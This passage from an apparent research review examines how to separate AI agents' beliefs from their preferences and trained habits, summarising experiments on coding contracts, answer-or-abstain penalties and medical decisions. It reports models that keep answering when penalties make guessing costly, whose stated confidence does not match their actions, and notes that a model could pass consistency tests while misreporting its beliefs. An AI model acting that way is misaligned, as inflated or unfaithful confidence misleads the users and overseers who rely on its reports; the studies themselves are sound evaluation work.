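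Their criticism therefore applies most directly to the many later studies that used the same approximation, and less to Longholder, which they could not test properly. Among 1,060 executives who worked at two companies between 2006 and 2014, they could identify only 12 who had held a sufficiently valuable option to its last year. Most executives do not stay long enough at two companies to be classified twice.

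Malmendier and Tate faced the same problem when they extended their work to later years. With Yan, they rebuilt the indicators for 1992 to 2007 from ExecuComp and a separate database of insider trades (*Internet Appendix to "Overconfidence and Early-life Experiences"*, 2011). Two studies can therefore use the same name for an indicator but classify CEOs from different information. Bayat and colleagues also cite Hill, Kern and White (2014), who compared seven measures of executive overconfidence and concluded that they did not all measure the same thing.

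### What "validated" means for these indicators

Some evidence supports using Longholder to compare groups. The CEOs it classified as overconfident made more acquisitions, and investors thought less of their deals. Their investment also followed cash flow most closely in the companies where overconfidence should matter most. Each rival explanation can account for some of these findings, but overconfidence accounts for more of them. Lower ability is the next-best explanation, and the evidence that distinguishes the two comes from nine Longholders.

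The indicators are "validated" in a weaker sense than stated probabilities, whose calibration researchers can check. When the CEOs decided to hold, nobody recorded what they expected their share prices to do, so there is no belief to compare with the outcome. The indicators also do not measure how overconfident a CEO was. Malmendier and Tate avoided a continuous scale because a more overconfident CEO will not necessarily show a stronger link between investment and cash flow.

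Validating a measure on a group of executives also doesn't show that it is right about any one of them. Someone who holds an option until its last year may be overconfident, comfortable with risk, postponing a tax bill or following a rule set by the board. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to see the same person choose again with different stakes and different information. They could rarely arrange that for CEOs, but they can do it with an AI agent.

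## Separating an agent's beliefs from its preferences and habits

An agent that submits a bad patch may be overconfident. Its choice may instead reflect its preferences, or a trained habit of answering, continuing or finishing regardless of the case. Researchers can try to separate these explanations by changing the stakes, the odds or the information the agent has. To know which to change, they need an account of how choices relate to beliefs.

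### Probability as a betting rate

In 1926, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by the odds at which they would bet on it. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed a similar account in 1937. Suppose someone would buy a ticket that pays $1 if a patch works for up to 70 cents, and would sell it for any higher price. On this account, they believe the patch has a 70% chance of working.

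Betting rates must be consistent with one another to count as probabilities. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the patch works, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it fails, has spent $1.20 and will get back $1. Economists call this a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Nobody can construct one against a person whose betting rates obey the rules of probability.

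Bets for money are an imperfect measure of belief, because people differ in how much they want the money and how much they dislike risk. In 1954, Leonard Savage showed that if someone's preferences among uncertain options meet certain consistency conditions, they choose as if they were maximizing expected utility, with a probability for every event, representing their beliefs, and a utility for every outcome, representing their values. To get a single set of probabilities from the choices, Savage had to assume that the value of an outcome does not depend on the event that produces it. Without that assumption, different probabilities can explain the same choices.

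Savage's theory also relies on a very large set of choices, while a researcher often sees only a few. Suppose an agent gains *g* if its patch works and loses *l* if it fails, and believes the chance of success is *p*. It should submit the patch if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, or equivalently, if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *l*/*g*. An agent that submits could believe the patch has a 90% chance of working and consider a failure eight times as bad as a success is good. It could also believe the chance is only 20% and consider a failure a fifth as bad as a success is good, and countless other combinations would explain the same choice.

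More choices of the same kind may not help much in separating an agent's beliefs from its preferences. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated decision makers with preset beliefs and utilities and tried to recover both from their choices. How closely each decision maker followed expected utility could be estimated fairly precisely, but the estimates of beliefs and utilities remained highly uncertain. Choices depend on beliefs and utilities only through expected utility, so an error in estimating one can offset an error in estimating the other.

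### The action threshold

A simple case is an agent that can either answer a question or abstain. It gains 1 point for a right answer, loses λ points for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. If it believes its answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × λ = *p*(1 + λ) − λ.

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, so the action threshold is

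τ = λ/(1 + λ).

With no penalty, the agent should always answer. A penalty of 1 point puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 4 at 80% and a penalty of 9 at 90%.

Now suppose λ is 4 and the agent answers every question, but only 55% of its answers are right. It scores 0.55 − 0.45 × 4 = −1.25 points per question, and would have done better by never answering. If it was trying to maximize its score, it must have thought each answer had at least an 80% chance of being right, so its revealed belief is at least 25 percentage points above its accuracy.

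The agent's choices are inconsistent with calibrated beliefs, even if its confidence varies between questions. Calibrated beliefs would average 55%, so at most 69% of them (55/80) could be 80% or higher. A calibrated agent would therefore abstain on at least 31% of the questions.

All of this assumes that the agent wants the highest average score. An agent with accurate beliefs might also answer every question because it likes risk, and would take a gamble with a known 55% chance of winning 1 point and a 45% chance of losing 4. Or it might underweight the penalty, counting each lost point as only *w* points. Its threshold for answering is then *w*λ/(1 + *w*λ). With *w* = 0.3 and λ = 4, that is just under 55%, so an agent that correctly gave every answer a 55% chance of being right would answer every question. Finally, training may have left the agent with a habit of answering, in which case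 we can't infer its beliefs from its choices.

### Changing the stakes and the odds

The most direct test is to change the penalty for errors. RiskEval does this to see whether language models abstain more often as the penalty rises. An agent that acts on its beliefs should do so, while an agent with a fixed habit of answering will answer as often when the penalty λ is 99 as when it is 1.

However, an agent that responds to the penalty is not necessarily overconfident. Suppose one agent believes each of its answers has an 85% chance of being right and gives points their full weight. It will stop answering when λ exceeds 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A second agent correctly believes each of its answers has a 55% chance of being right, but gives the penalty a fifth of its stated weight. It will stop when λ exceeds 5 × 0.55/0.45, or about 6.1. A researcher who tested penalties of 1, 4 and 9 would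 see both agents answer at 1 and 4 and stop at 9, and so could not tell them apart.

Bets with known odds would distinguish an overconfident agent from one that underweights the penalty. The researcher can offer each agent a bet that wins 1 point with a stated chance and otherwise loses 4, and raise that chance until the agent accepts. The overconfident agent will accept at 80%, where the bet breaks even, while the agent that underweights the penalty will accept at 44%.

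This works because a single number summarizes the agent's attitude to both risk and the penalty. Let the utility of a wrong answer be 0, that of a right answer 1, and that of abstaining *v*. The agent should answer when *p* is at least *v*. If it takes the points at face value, *v* is 0.8, because abstaining is four-fifths of the way from losing 4 points to gaining 1. A liking for risk or a disregard for the penalty lowers *v*. The researcher knows *p* in the bet, and so can learn *v* from the point at which the agent switches. The agent's choice on a real question then shows whether its belief is above or below that value. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann used a similar combination of known and unknown odds in their 1963 theory of subjective probability.

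Two further tests help identify the cause. To tell whether an agent likes risk or disregards the penalty, a researcher can offer it a choice between a sure 0.6 points and a 55% chance of 1 point. The gamble has no penalty, so only an agent that likes risk should take it. To detect a habit of answering, the researcher can deduct 1 point for a right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so that abstaining is better whatever the agent believes.

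The table shows what each explanation predicts for an agent whose answers are right 55% of the time.

| Why the agent answers too often | As the penalty rises | Bet with a known 55% chance of winning 1 and otherwise losing 4 | When every answer costs points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Answers less | Declines | Abstains |
| Liking for risk | Answers less | Accepts | Abstains |
| Too little weight on the penalty | Answers less | Accepts | Abstains |
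| Habit of answering | No change | May decline | Answers |

Real agents may fit more than one row. An agent that ignores the points completely and an agent with a habit of answering questions will both answer regardless of the penalty, but only the first should also accept bad bets. A researcher can also tell the agent that only 55% of its answers to similar questions were right. An overconfident agent that believes this should start abstaining at a penalty of 4, so if the agent continues to answer, overconfidence is a less likely explanation.

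Bets with known odds are useful only if the researcher chooses them well. Helzner's simulations used a fixed set of 15 lotteries over three outcomes. Adding lotteries with stated odds made it possible in principle to identify the decision makers' utilities, but in practice it narrowed the uncertainty about them by less than 1% compared with the same number of ordinary choices. A researcher learns little from offering a bet with a 10% or 99% chance of winning to an agent that switches at 80%, so raising the odds in steps and adding more bets near the switching point should be more informative. Helzner leaves the design of better lotteries to future work.

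### Rewards that cancel risk attitude

Economists have also devised ways to measure beliefs without first measuring risk attitude. In one, a person states the probability *r* that their answer is right, and the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 100%. If the number is above *r*, the person gets a lottery with that chance of winning a prize. Otherwise, they win the same prize if their answer is right. Risk attitude has no effect because both options are gambles for the same prize, as in Blavatskyy's experiment. Unlike that experiment, this method produces a numerical probability.

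Someone who believes their answer has probability *p* of being right, and reports *r*, expects to win with probability *pr* + (1 − *r*²)/2. This is highest when *r* = *p*, so the best strategy is to report the belief accurately. Another method gets the same result by using a squared-error score, such as the Brier score, to set the person's chance of winning a fixed prize.

The incentive to report a belief accurately can be weak even for someone who wants the prize. A person whose true belief is 55% has a 65% chance of winning if they report 55% and 62% if they report 80%. Someone who doesn't care about the prize loses nothing by reporting 80%.

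Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that separating beliefs from preferences is a serious problem for language models, because it is hard to justify assuming any particular utility for a model or to give it a credible incentive in a simulation.

The researchers also told models that a squared-error rule would score their probabilities. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, this changed the stated probabilities by about as much as asking the same question again. For Llama 4 Scout, the typical change was 22 percentage points, compared with about 10 points when the original question was repeated. The lack of a clear effect on GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 is hard to interpret, because those models may already have been reporting their beliefs as well as they could, or the announced score may not have influenced them.

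### Testing stated beliefs without assuming preferences

Yamin and colleagues instead looked for tests that work whatever the model's preferences are. They give the example of a medical agent that doesn't ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may prefer not to burden the patient. A developer would need a different fix for each problem.

For each case, researchers gave a model the same evidence in two separate conversations, asking for a probability in one and a decision in the other, so that the stated number couldn't influence the decision. They also knew the true outcome. They then asked whether a roughly rational decision maker who really held the stated belief could have made the same choices.

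Their definition of "roughly rational" is *perturbed utility maximization*. Instead of always choosing the best action, the decision maker has a probability *q* of choosing each action and sets these probabilities to maximize

Σ *q*ₐ*U*ₐ − *C*(*q*),

where *U*ₐ is the expected utility of action *a* under the decision maker's beliefs. *C* is a strictly convex function that can make it costly to concentrate on one action or to depart from a default. The utility of an outcome may depend on the action and the true state of the world, but not directly on the evidence. If it could depend on the evidence, any behavior at all would count as rational.

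This covers many kinds of imperfect choice. When λ is 4 and the agent believes its answer has a 55% chance of being correct, answering is worth −1.25 and abstaining is worth 0. With one standard choice of *C*, the agent's odds of answering are e^−1.25 to 1, so it answers 22% of the time. Another choice of *C* penalizes departures from a default policy, much as some training methods keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. If the default is to answer 95% of the time, the odds become 19 × e^−1.25 to 1, and the agent answers 84% of the time. Both agents have the same belief and utilities, but the second has something like a trained habit, although it can still respond to the stakes.

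The first test is *conditional independence*. Once we know the decision maker's belief, also knowing the action should not help us predict the truth. Suppose a model assigns each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 30% of the diagnosed patients and 30% of the others have the disease, the model passes. If 18 of the 40 diagnosed patients have it (45%) but only 12 of the other 60 do (20%), then the model's decisions reflect information missing from its stated probability.

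A perturbed utility maximizer must pass the test if the stated probability is its true belief, because the evidence affects its choices only through that belief. Any remaining variation in its actions is unrelated to the truth. This also holds for people who dislike losses or distort probabilities in the ways described by prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose under risk, so unusual attitudes to risk cannot explain a failure.

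The second test is *cyclic monotonicity*. In general, it requires that for any series of beliefs *b*₁, …, *b*ₘ, with *b*ₘ₊₁ = *b*₁,

Σ *q*(*b*ᵢ) · (*U*(*b*ᵢ) − *U*(*b*ᵢ₊₁)) ≥ 0.

Reshuffling the decision maker's choice probabilities among its beliefs would not raise its total expected utility. The total of the *C* terms would stay the same, so any gain would mean that the original choices were not optimal.

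The condition is simpler when there are only two possible states, such as ill and healthy. For each action, let *d* be how much better the action is when the patient is ill than when they are healthy. Diagnosing the disease would normally have a high *d*, ruling it out would have a low one, and deferring would fall in between. As the stated probability of illness rises, the average *d* of the model's choices should never fall. Yamin and colleagues don't know the values of *d*, so they search for values that make the average rise across five groups of increasing stated probability. Their statistic is the smallest increase from one group to the next, under the values of *d* that make this increase as large as possible. It is negative if no values keep the average from falling.

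If we assume nothing about the utilities, the two tests together capture everything that choices can reveal about a stated belief under this definition of rationality. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both, some perturbed utility maximizer who truly holds the stated belief would produce the same data. For this result, *C* only needs to be convex, not strictly convex. If a model fails either test, no such decision maker exists.

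Yamin and colleagues compare passing these tests to failing to disprove the stated belief, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while misreporting its beliefs. Passing also doesn't mean that the belief is accurate. An agent that states 85% confidence, acts on it and is right 55% of the time can pass both tests.

An agent that always answers can also pass the tests, whatever probabilities it states. Its action never varies, so it carries no information about the truth and never moves in the wrong direction. Even a doctor who diagnosed illness less often as the stated probability rose could pass, because the tests allow for a preference for wrong diagnoses. The tests can therefore show that stated probabilities do not adequately explain an agent's choices, but they cannot identify a fixed habit, because doing so requires changing the stakes.

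### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four diagnostic tasks. Two used real data, one from heart patients' electrocardiograms and demographic details and the other from a US telephone survey that included people with diabetes or prediabetes. The remaining two used probability models that a pediatrics expert had built for fever and for infant crying, where the question was whether the baby had colic. The researchers sampled 200 cases per task and repeated each five times.

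The models tested were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model first answered whether it could make a decision, then gave the decision it would make if it had to. If it answered that it could not, its action counted as deferring.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the conditional-independence test. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each patient's true condition from the stated probability, then added the language model's action as a second input. The table shows how much the action reduced the squared prediction error, along with the average monotonicity statistic.

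| Model | Reduction in error from adding the action (95% interval) | Average monotonicity statistic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 0.074 |

The stated probabilities left out the most information on heart disease, where adding the agent's action reduced the error by an average of 16%, compared with 2% for fever. Recalibrating the probabilities did not help, because recalibration cannot add information they lack.

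The models did better on monotonicity. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices moved clearly in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. In six, the margin was not clearly different from zero. Only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly violated the condition. Results were weakest on the diabetes task, where no model was clearly above zero. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a monotonicity statistic of zero on that task, and adding its action did not reduce the prediction error. A model that took nearly the same action for every patient would produce this pattern, so such a result is weak evidence that beliefs guided the choices.

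Yamin and colleagues interpret the failures of the first test as evidence that the stated probabilities leave out information the models have. Noise may explain part of the result, since the stated probabilities varied by about 9 to 11 points when the researchers repeated the same question. If each number is a noisy reading of a steadier belief, the action will add information beyond that number even if the model isn't withholding anything. Averaging many answers to the same question would reduce this noise.

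The researchers also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. A patient's chance of heart disease before a test should equal the average of the chances after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. The language models generally departed from this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the same data did. No model was consistently best, and models that did well on the decision tests did not always do well on this check.

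These findings support using stated probabilities from the stronger models as a rough guide to their decisions. They do not show whether the models were overconfident, because the tests examined the link between belief and action, not the accuracy of the belief. The prompts also did not specify how harmful a wrong diagnosis would be, so there was no known action threshold to compare the decisions with. The models date from 2025 and judged single cases from a short description, without tools or a chance to gather more evidence.

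### Estimating preferences and noise together

Another approach is to specify what an agent might care about and how it might make mistakes, and then estimate both from many choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026) did this for attitudes to risk in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They had 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated average return and standard deviation. Because the prompt gave these figures, differences in belief should have played little part. The models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first.

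Buchanan and Foster assumed that the value of a portfolio was μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the average return in percent and σ is the standard deviation. A higher β means greater risk aversion. A second number, κ, measures how strongly differences in value affect the choice. All 12 models were risk-averse, with β ranging from 0.003 to 0.011.

Suppose a model must choose between a safe portfolio, with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one, with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 35%. The estimates imply that Qwen 3 8B would choose the risky portfolio 73% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 46%, and Ministral 3 8B 33%. Llama's estimated risk aversion is among the highest, but its choices are close to even because its very low κ makes them noisy. Someone who saw only the 46% could mistake that noise for a neutral attitude to risk.

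If this risk aversion carried over to answering questions, it would strengthen the case that the agent in the earlier example is overconfident. A risk-averse agent should require more than an 80% chance of being right when the penalty is 4, so answering everything would imply an even higher belief. But people's risk attitudes often differ between settings, and Buchanan and Foster caution that their estimates may not apply outside the portfolio task. Training can also change risk attitudes. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two levels of risk aversion, its choices closely matched both targets. A developer could therefore change how often an agent gambles without changing its beliefs.

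Most of the models in the portfolio study also showed something close to a habit, strongly favoring one label over the other when the two portfolios were identical. All but one of the seven open-weight models leaned toward the first option. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this bias by presenting every pair in both orders. Despite the bias, when one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, every model was more likely to choose it.

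An answer-or-abstain experiment needs the same correction, because listing "answer" first could make an agent look overconfident when its belief is near the threshold. The available options can also affect choices. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others changed the relative odds of choosing each of the original two, though the effect varied widely by model. Similarly, giving an agent the option to ask for help may change how it chooses between answering and abstaining.

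Forcing a choice can also make a weak preference look strong. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the values they favored in concrete dilemmas. When the models had to pick one value each time, Llama 3.1 405B's two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When the models could also say "equal preference" or "depends" while ranking the values, the correlation rose to about 0.7. But when the models could give those answers in the dilemmas too, many did so most of the time, and the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

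These choices were about values rather than probabilities, but the same problem can affect bets. An agent with no settled view of its chances must still choose whether to answer, and a researcher will infer a belief from that choice. Repeating the choice and letting the agent express indifference would help show when that inference is unreliable.

Preferences are also harder to measure in more complicated tasks. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games lasting up to five rounds. Players could contribute to a common fund in one game, had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss in another, and drew on a resource that could run out in the third. The models knew the rule their partner would follow, so their choices depended less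 on mistaken beliefs about the partner.

Abels and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated five features of its decision-making: how closely its choices followed its preferences, how much it discounted the future, how often it looked only one step ahead, how strongly it tended to repeat its last action, and how often it chose at random. The last two resemble habits, since they affect choices regardless of the model's preferences.

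Including these features improved predictions of held-out choices. A version that assumed near-perfect planning and estimated only preferences did worse. Its preference estimates would also have reflected some of the models' mistakes. For example, a low contribution to the common fund could come from selfishness or from failing to look ahead.

However, Abels and colleagues say that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. Helzner takes a narrower approach, estimating how closely a model's choices follow expected utility while leaving its exact beliefs and utilities uncertain. Helzner tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and bets on urns, and found that a setting controlling the randomness of the models' output affected this measure in two of the four combinations of model and task, with inconclusive results in the other two.

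The games are also a reason for caution about known-odds bets. Abels and colleagues gave the same models 15 simpler tests of their preferences, most of them based on established experiments with people. Without instructions about what to value, the models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in those tests, but almost none in the games. The difference remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning cannot fully explain it.

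Estimates from one game were better at predicting choices in another. This suggests that a researcher should measure an agent's attitude to risk with bets that closely resemble the task. For example, the researcher could tell a coding agent how often similar patches had passed their tests, then let it submit a patch or hand it back. A choice between abstract lotteries may reveal a preference that the agent does not apply when it writes code.

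Instructions about stakes may not fully solve the problem either. Abels and colleagues also told the models what to value, and the models broadly complied. But when the intended weight on money was a third or a half, the average weights estimated from the games were almost the same, at 0.47 and 0.48. If agents respond to stated penalties in the same way, they may distinguish a harmless error from a disastrous one but treat penalties of 4 and 9 almost alike. A researcher who assumed the agents applied the penalties as stated would then infer different beliefs from choices that reflected the same belief.

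## Taking risks: bets, contracts and answering under penalty

Researchers have offered language models contracts to accept or decline, questions to answer or skip, bets whose size they choose, and investments. Each offer has an action threshold. If we assume that the agent wants the highest average payoff, taking the risk implies that its belief is above the threshold.

| Offer | Risky choice | Belief the choice implies |
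|---|---|---|
| A coding contract that pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure | Accept | At least a 50% chance of success |
| A question worth 1 point if right and −100 if wrong | Answer | At least a 99% chance of being right |
| An even-odds bet on a prediction | Bet | At least a 50% chance of being right, whatever the stake |
| A sure $3, or a stock that either gains or loses $10 | Buy the stock | At least a 65% chance of a gain |

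These figures are only as good as the assumption behind them, and experiments disagree about how far models respond to the payoffs at all.

### Coding contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. They first asked each model to read 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and state its chance of solving each one before attempting it. They switched off extended reasoning so that a model could not work out the solution first. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Only the Claude models became steadily less overconfident as their general ability rose.

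Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. Each contract was to write one Python function, and it paid $1 if the code passed every test and charged the model $1 if it did not. The tasks came from 271 that all the models had solved and 193 that none had. Nine tasks can form 512 patterns of solvable and unsolvable, and the researchers used each pattern once, so every model could succeed at exactly half of its contracts overall. A model that accepted everything or declined everything would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could fulfill would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

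The model answered each offer with one line that gave its likelihood of success and then YES or NO. It wrote the code and received a pass or fail result only if it accepted, so a model that had become too cautious got little evidence of its error.

GPT-4.1's stated probabilities and acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 gained most from experience, mainly by accepting fewer contracts rather than by getting much better at picking them. At the ninth contract, every model's average stated probability of success was still above 50%, even though each had failed half the time.

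The acceptance rates alone are weak evidence of overconfidence. With even odds and a 50% success rate, an agent that correctly gave every contract a 50% chance would be indifferent, and might accept them all. The inference is stronger if the agent is risk-averse. A calibrated agent that needed a 70% chance of success before accepting could accept at most 71% of the contracts (50/70), so a higher rate from an agent with that threshold would show that its beliefs were too optimistic. To use this argument, a researcher needs to know the agent's threshold from some other source. A $4 penalty would also have made the test harder.

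### Were the decisions rational?

Barkan and colleagues estimated the thresholds from the models' stated probabilities. They grouped the offers by the model's profit at the time, from −$8 to $8, and found the threshold in each group that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds reproduced nearly all of the models' decisions.

A rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining at its cutoff, which makes it possible to work out a utility function. If *p* is the cutoff when profit is *w*, then

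*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

Suppose an agent that has earned nothing so far accepts only when it states at least a 70% chance of success. Setting *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 gives *u*(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times as much to this agent as gaining one. Repeating the calculation at each level of profit gives the whole utility function. By this measure, all the models were risk-averse at every level, though most were less so once they had lost more than $2.

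Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models' decisions were approximately rational and that the models did badly because their probabilities were too high. For example, an agent with a 70% cutoff might state an 80% chance of solving a task when its real chance is 50%. It would accept the contract, expecting to earn 60 cents on average, when the true average is zero.

The method partly guarantees this conclusion. Rearranging the equation shows that each step up in utility is (1 − *p*)/*p* times the step below it, so any cutoff between 0 and 100% produces a utility function that rises with profit, one of the two requirements for rationality. A model could still fail the other requirement by having no consistent cutoff, but a model that accepts 95% of its offers will match a very low cutoff 95% of the time, whatever probabilities it states. The close fit is more informative for a model like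 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ended up declining about half of its offers.

The risk aversion may not be real either. A risk-neutral agent that says 70% when it believes 50% will also start accepting break-even contracts at a stated 70%, so it will look cautious when it is only exaggerating. The models were also instructed to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed", which could have made them look risk-averse too. Bets with known odds would help separate these explanations.

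It is also unclear how much we can infer about belief from the agreement between numbers and decisions. The model gave its number just before its decision, so it could have chosen YES or NO to match. Kumaran, who asked for the decision separately, still found that stated confidence predicted it well. But the part of stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain barely predicted whether the answer was right, though it still predicted whether the model would commit to it. In Gemma 4, strengthening or weakening an internal signal specific to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained. A stated probability can apparently influence a choice even when it is a poor estimate of the chance of success.

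So the contract experiment gives good evidence that the models' decisions followed their stated probabilities when the stakes were fixed and the decision and probability appeared side by side. It gives weaker evidence that the models believed those probabilities.

### Confidence during longer tasks

Barkan and colleagues also tracked confidence while agents worked. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported problem in existing software. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and after each call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

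All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. At first, the Sonnet models raised their estimates mostly on tasks they would solve, which improved their discrimination. Their estimates then rose on the tasks they would fail too, and discrimination fell below its starting level. Several Sonnet models regained some discrimination when they reflected on the finished work. Models that used extended reasoning did no better than the rest.

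In the Kaddour study, Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell instead, but it was reading another agent's work, while the Sonnet models were judging their own. Doing the work may make an agent more optimistic about it, but this can't fully explain the difference, since the research agents in the Li study lost confidence during their own runs. The agents in Barkan's experiment also never had to decide whether to continue, so it's unclear whether their rising confidence would have kept them working on hopeless tasks.

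### Answering when mistakes cost more

Every contract had the same $1 stakes, but *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varies the stakes. Its RiskEval framework uses the answer-or-abstain scoring described earlier, with a penalty λ that ranges from 0.1 to 100 points. This moves the action threshold from 9% to 99%.

They tested ten models on very hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They described the scoring in the prompt and asked each model for its best answer and its confidence.

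The models answered almost everything, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence and their accuracy did not change much either, so they were not becoming more careful in some other way. Telling them to abstain if their confidence was too low made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues measured *policy consistency*, the share of decisions that match what the model's own stated confidence recommends. For example, if a model states 80% confidence and the penalty λ is 10, the threshold for answering is 91%, so the consistent decision is to abstain. Consistency was high for penalties up to 5, but this shows little, because models that state high confidence should usually answer at low penalties anyway. Consistency collapsed on the two harder sets of questions when the penalty reached 10.

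The table shows results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ. A model that always abstained would score 0, and one that answered every question wrong would score close to −1. The last column shows what each model would have scored if a simple program had decided whether to answer by comparing the model's stated confidence with the threshold.

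| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Actual score | Score if its confidence decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The mechanical rule would have raised the scores of all ten models but left them below zero, so never answering would have been better still. The rule removes the action–belief gap, the mismatch between what a model does and what its confidence implies it should do, but it does not correct confidence that is too high.

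GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-Next show how different these two problems can be. GPT-5-nano gave itself about an even chance of being right, and nearly all of its losses came from answering despite that low confidence. Qwen3-Next stated 94%, which is close to the threshold for answering at these penalties, so its decisions were only slightly inconsistent with its confidence. Despite this small action–belief gap, it lost more than GPT-5-nano because its answers were usually wrong.

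The rule can also do harm when a model is underconfident. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 81% but was right far more often, and applying the rule would have lowered its score slightly.

### Why constant answering does not reveal a belief

Taken at face value, answering when λ is 100 implies that a model believes it has at least a 99% chance of being right, but GPT-5-nano's stated probability was 51%. This could mean that its real belief is far higher than its stated one, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's underlying probability might fit its decisions better than the number it gives.

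But the 99% figure depends on the penalty the experimenters chose. If Wang and colleagues had stopped at a penalty of 9, the same behavior would have implied a belief of at least 90%, and if they had gone up to 999, it would have implied at least 99.9%. The inferred belief measures something about the agent only if the agent starts to abstain at some penalty.

An offer in which answering cannot gain points is a better test of whether belief is driving the behavior. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) included one, with no points for a right answer and a loss of 1 point for a wrong one. The models still refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. When they instead faced a plain gamble with the same scoring, in which they could pick one of four boxes or refuse, they refused 93% to 99% of the time.

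The models therefore understood the payoffs and acted on them when there was no question to answer. This counts against both overconfidence and a general disregard for points as the main explanation. A trained habit of answering would produce this pattern. Wu and colleagues prefer a related explanation, that models can reason about expected value on its own but fail to when they must also answer a question and judge their confidence.

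They tested this by using separate calls for the answer, the confidence and the decision. On GPQA, with 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 8 for a wrong one, GPT-4o's average score rose from −3.21 to −0.05 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from −2.50 to −0.41. Asking for the same three steps within one reply helped much less, and did not help GPT-4o at all. When guessing was worthwhile, splitting the calls made the models refuse some questions they should have attempted. These models date from 2024, and the averages across all six were still well below zero at that penalty.

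The habit is probably related to how developers grade models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guessing. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

### Wording can matter more than the penalty

A more recent experiment, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), suggests that calling it a habit of *answering* may be too specific. It tested twelve versions of four small open models, including OLMo 3 7B and Tulu 3 8B, on short factual questions. The prompt used a scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing and an abstention earns *t*. A model should answer only if it believes its chance of being right is above *t*.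 Setting *t* to 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 is equivalent to a penalty of 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer when abstaining earns nothing.

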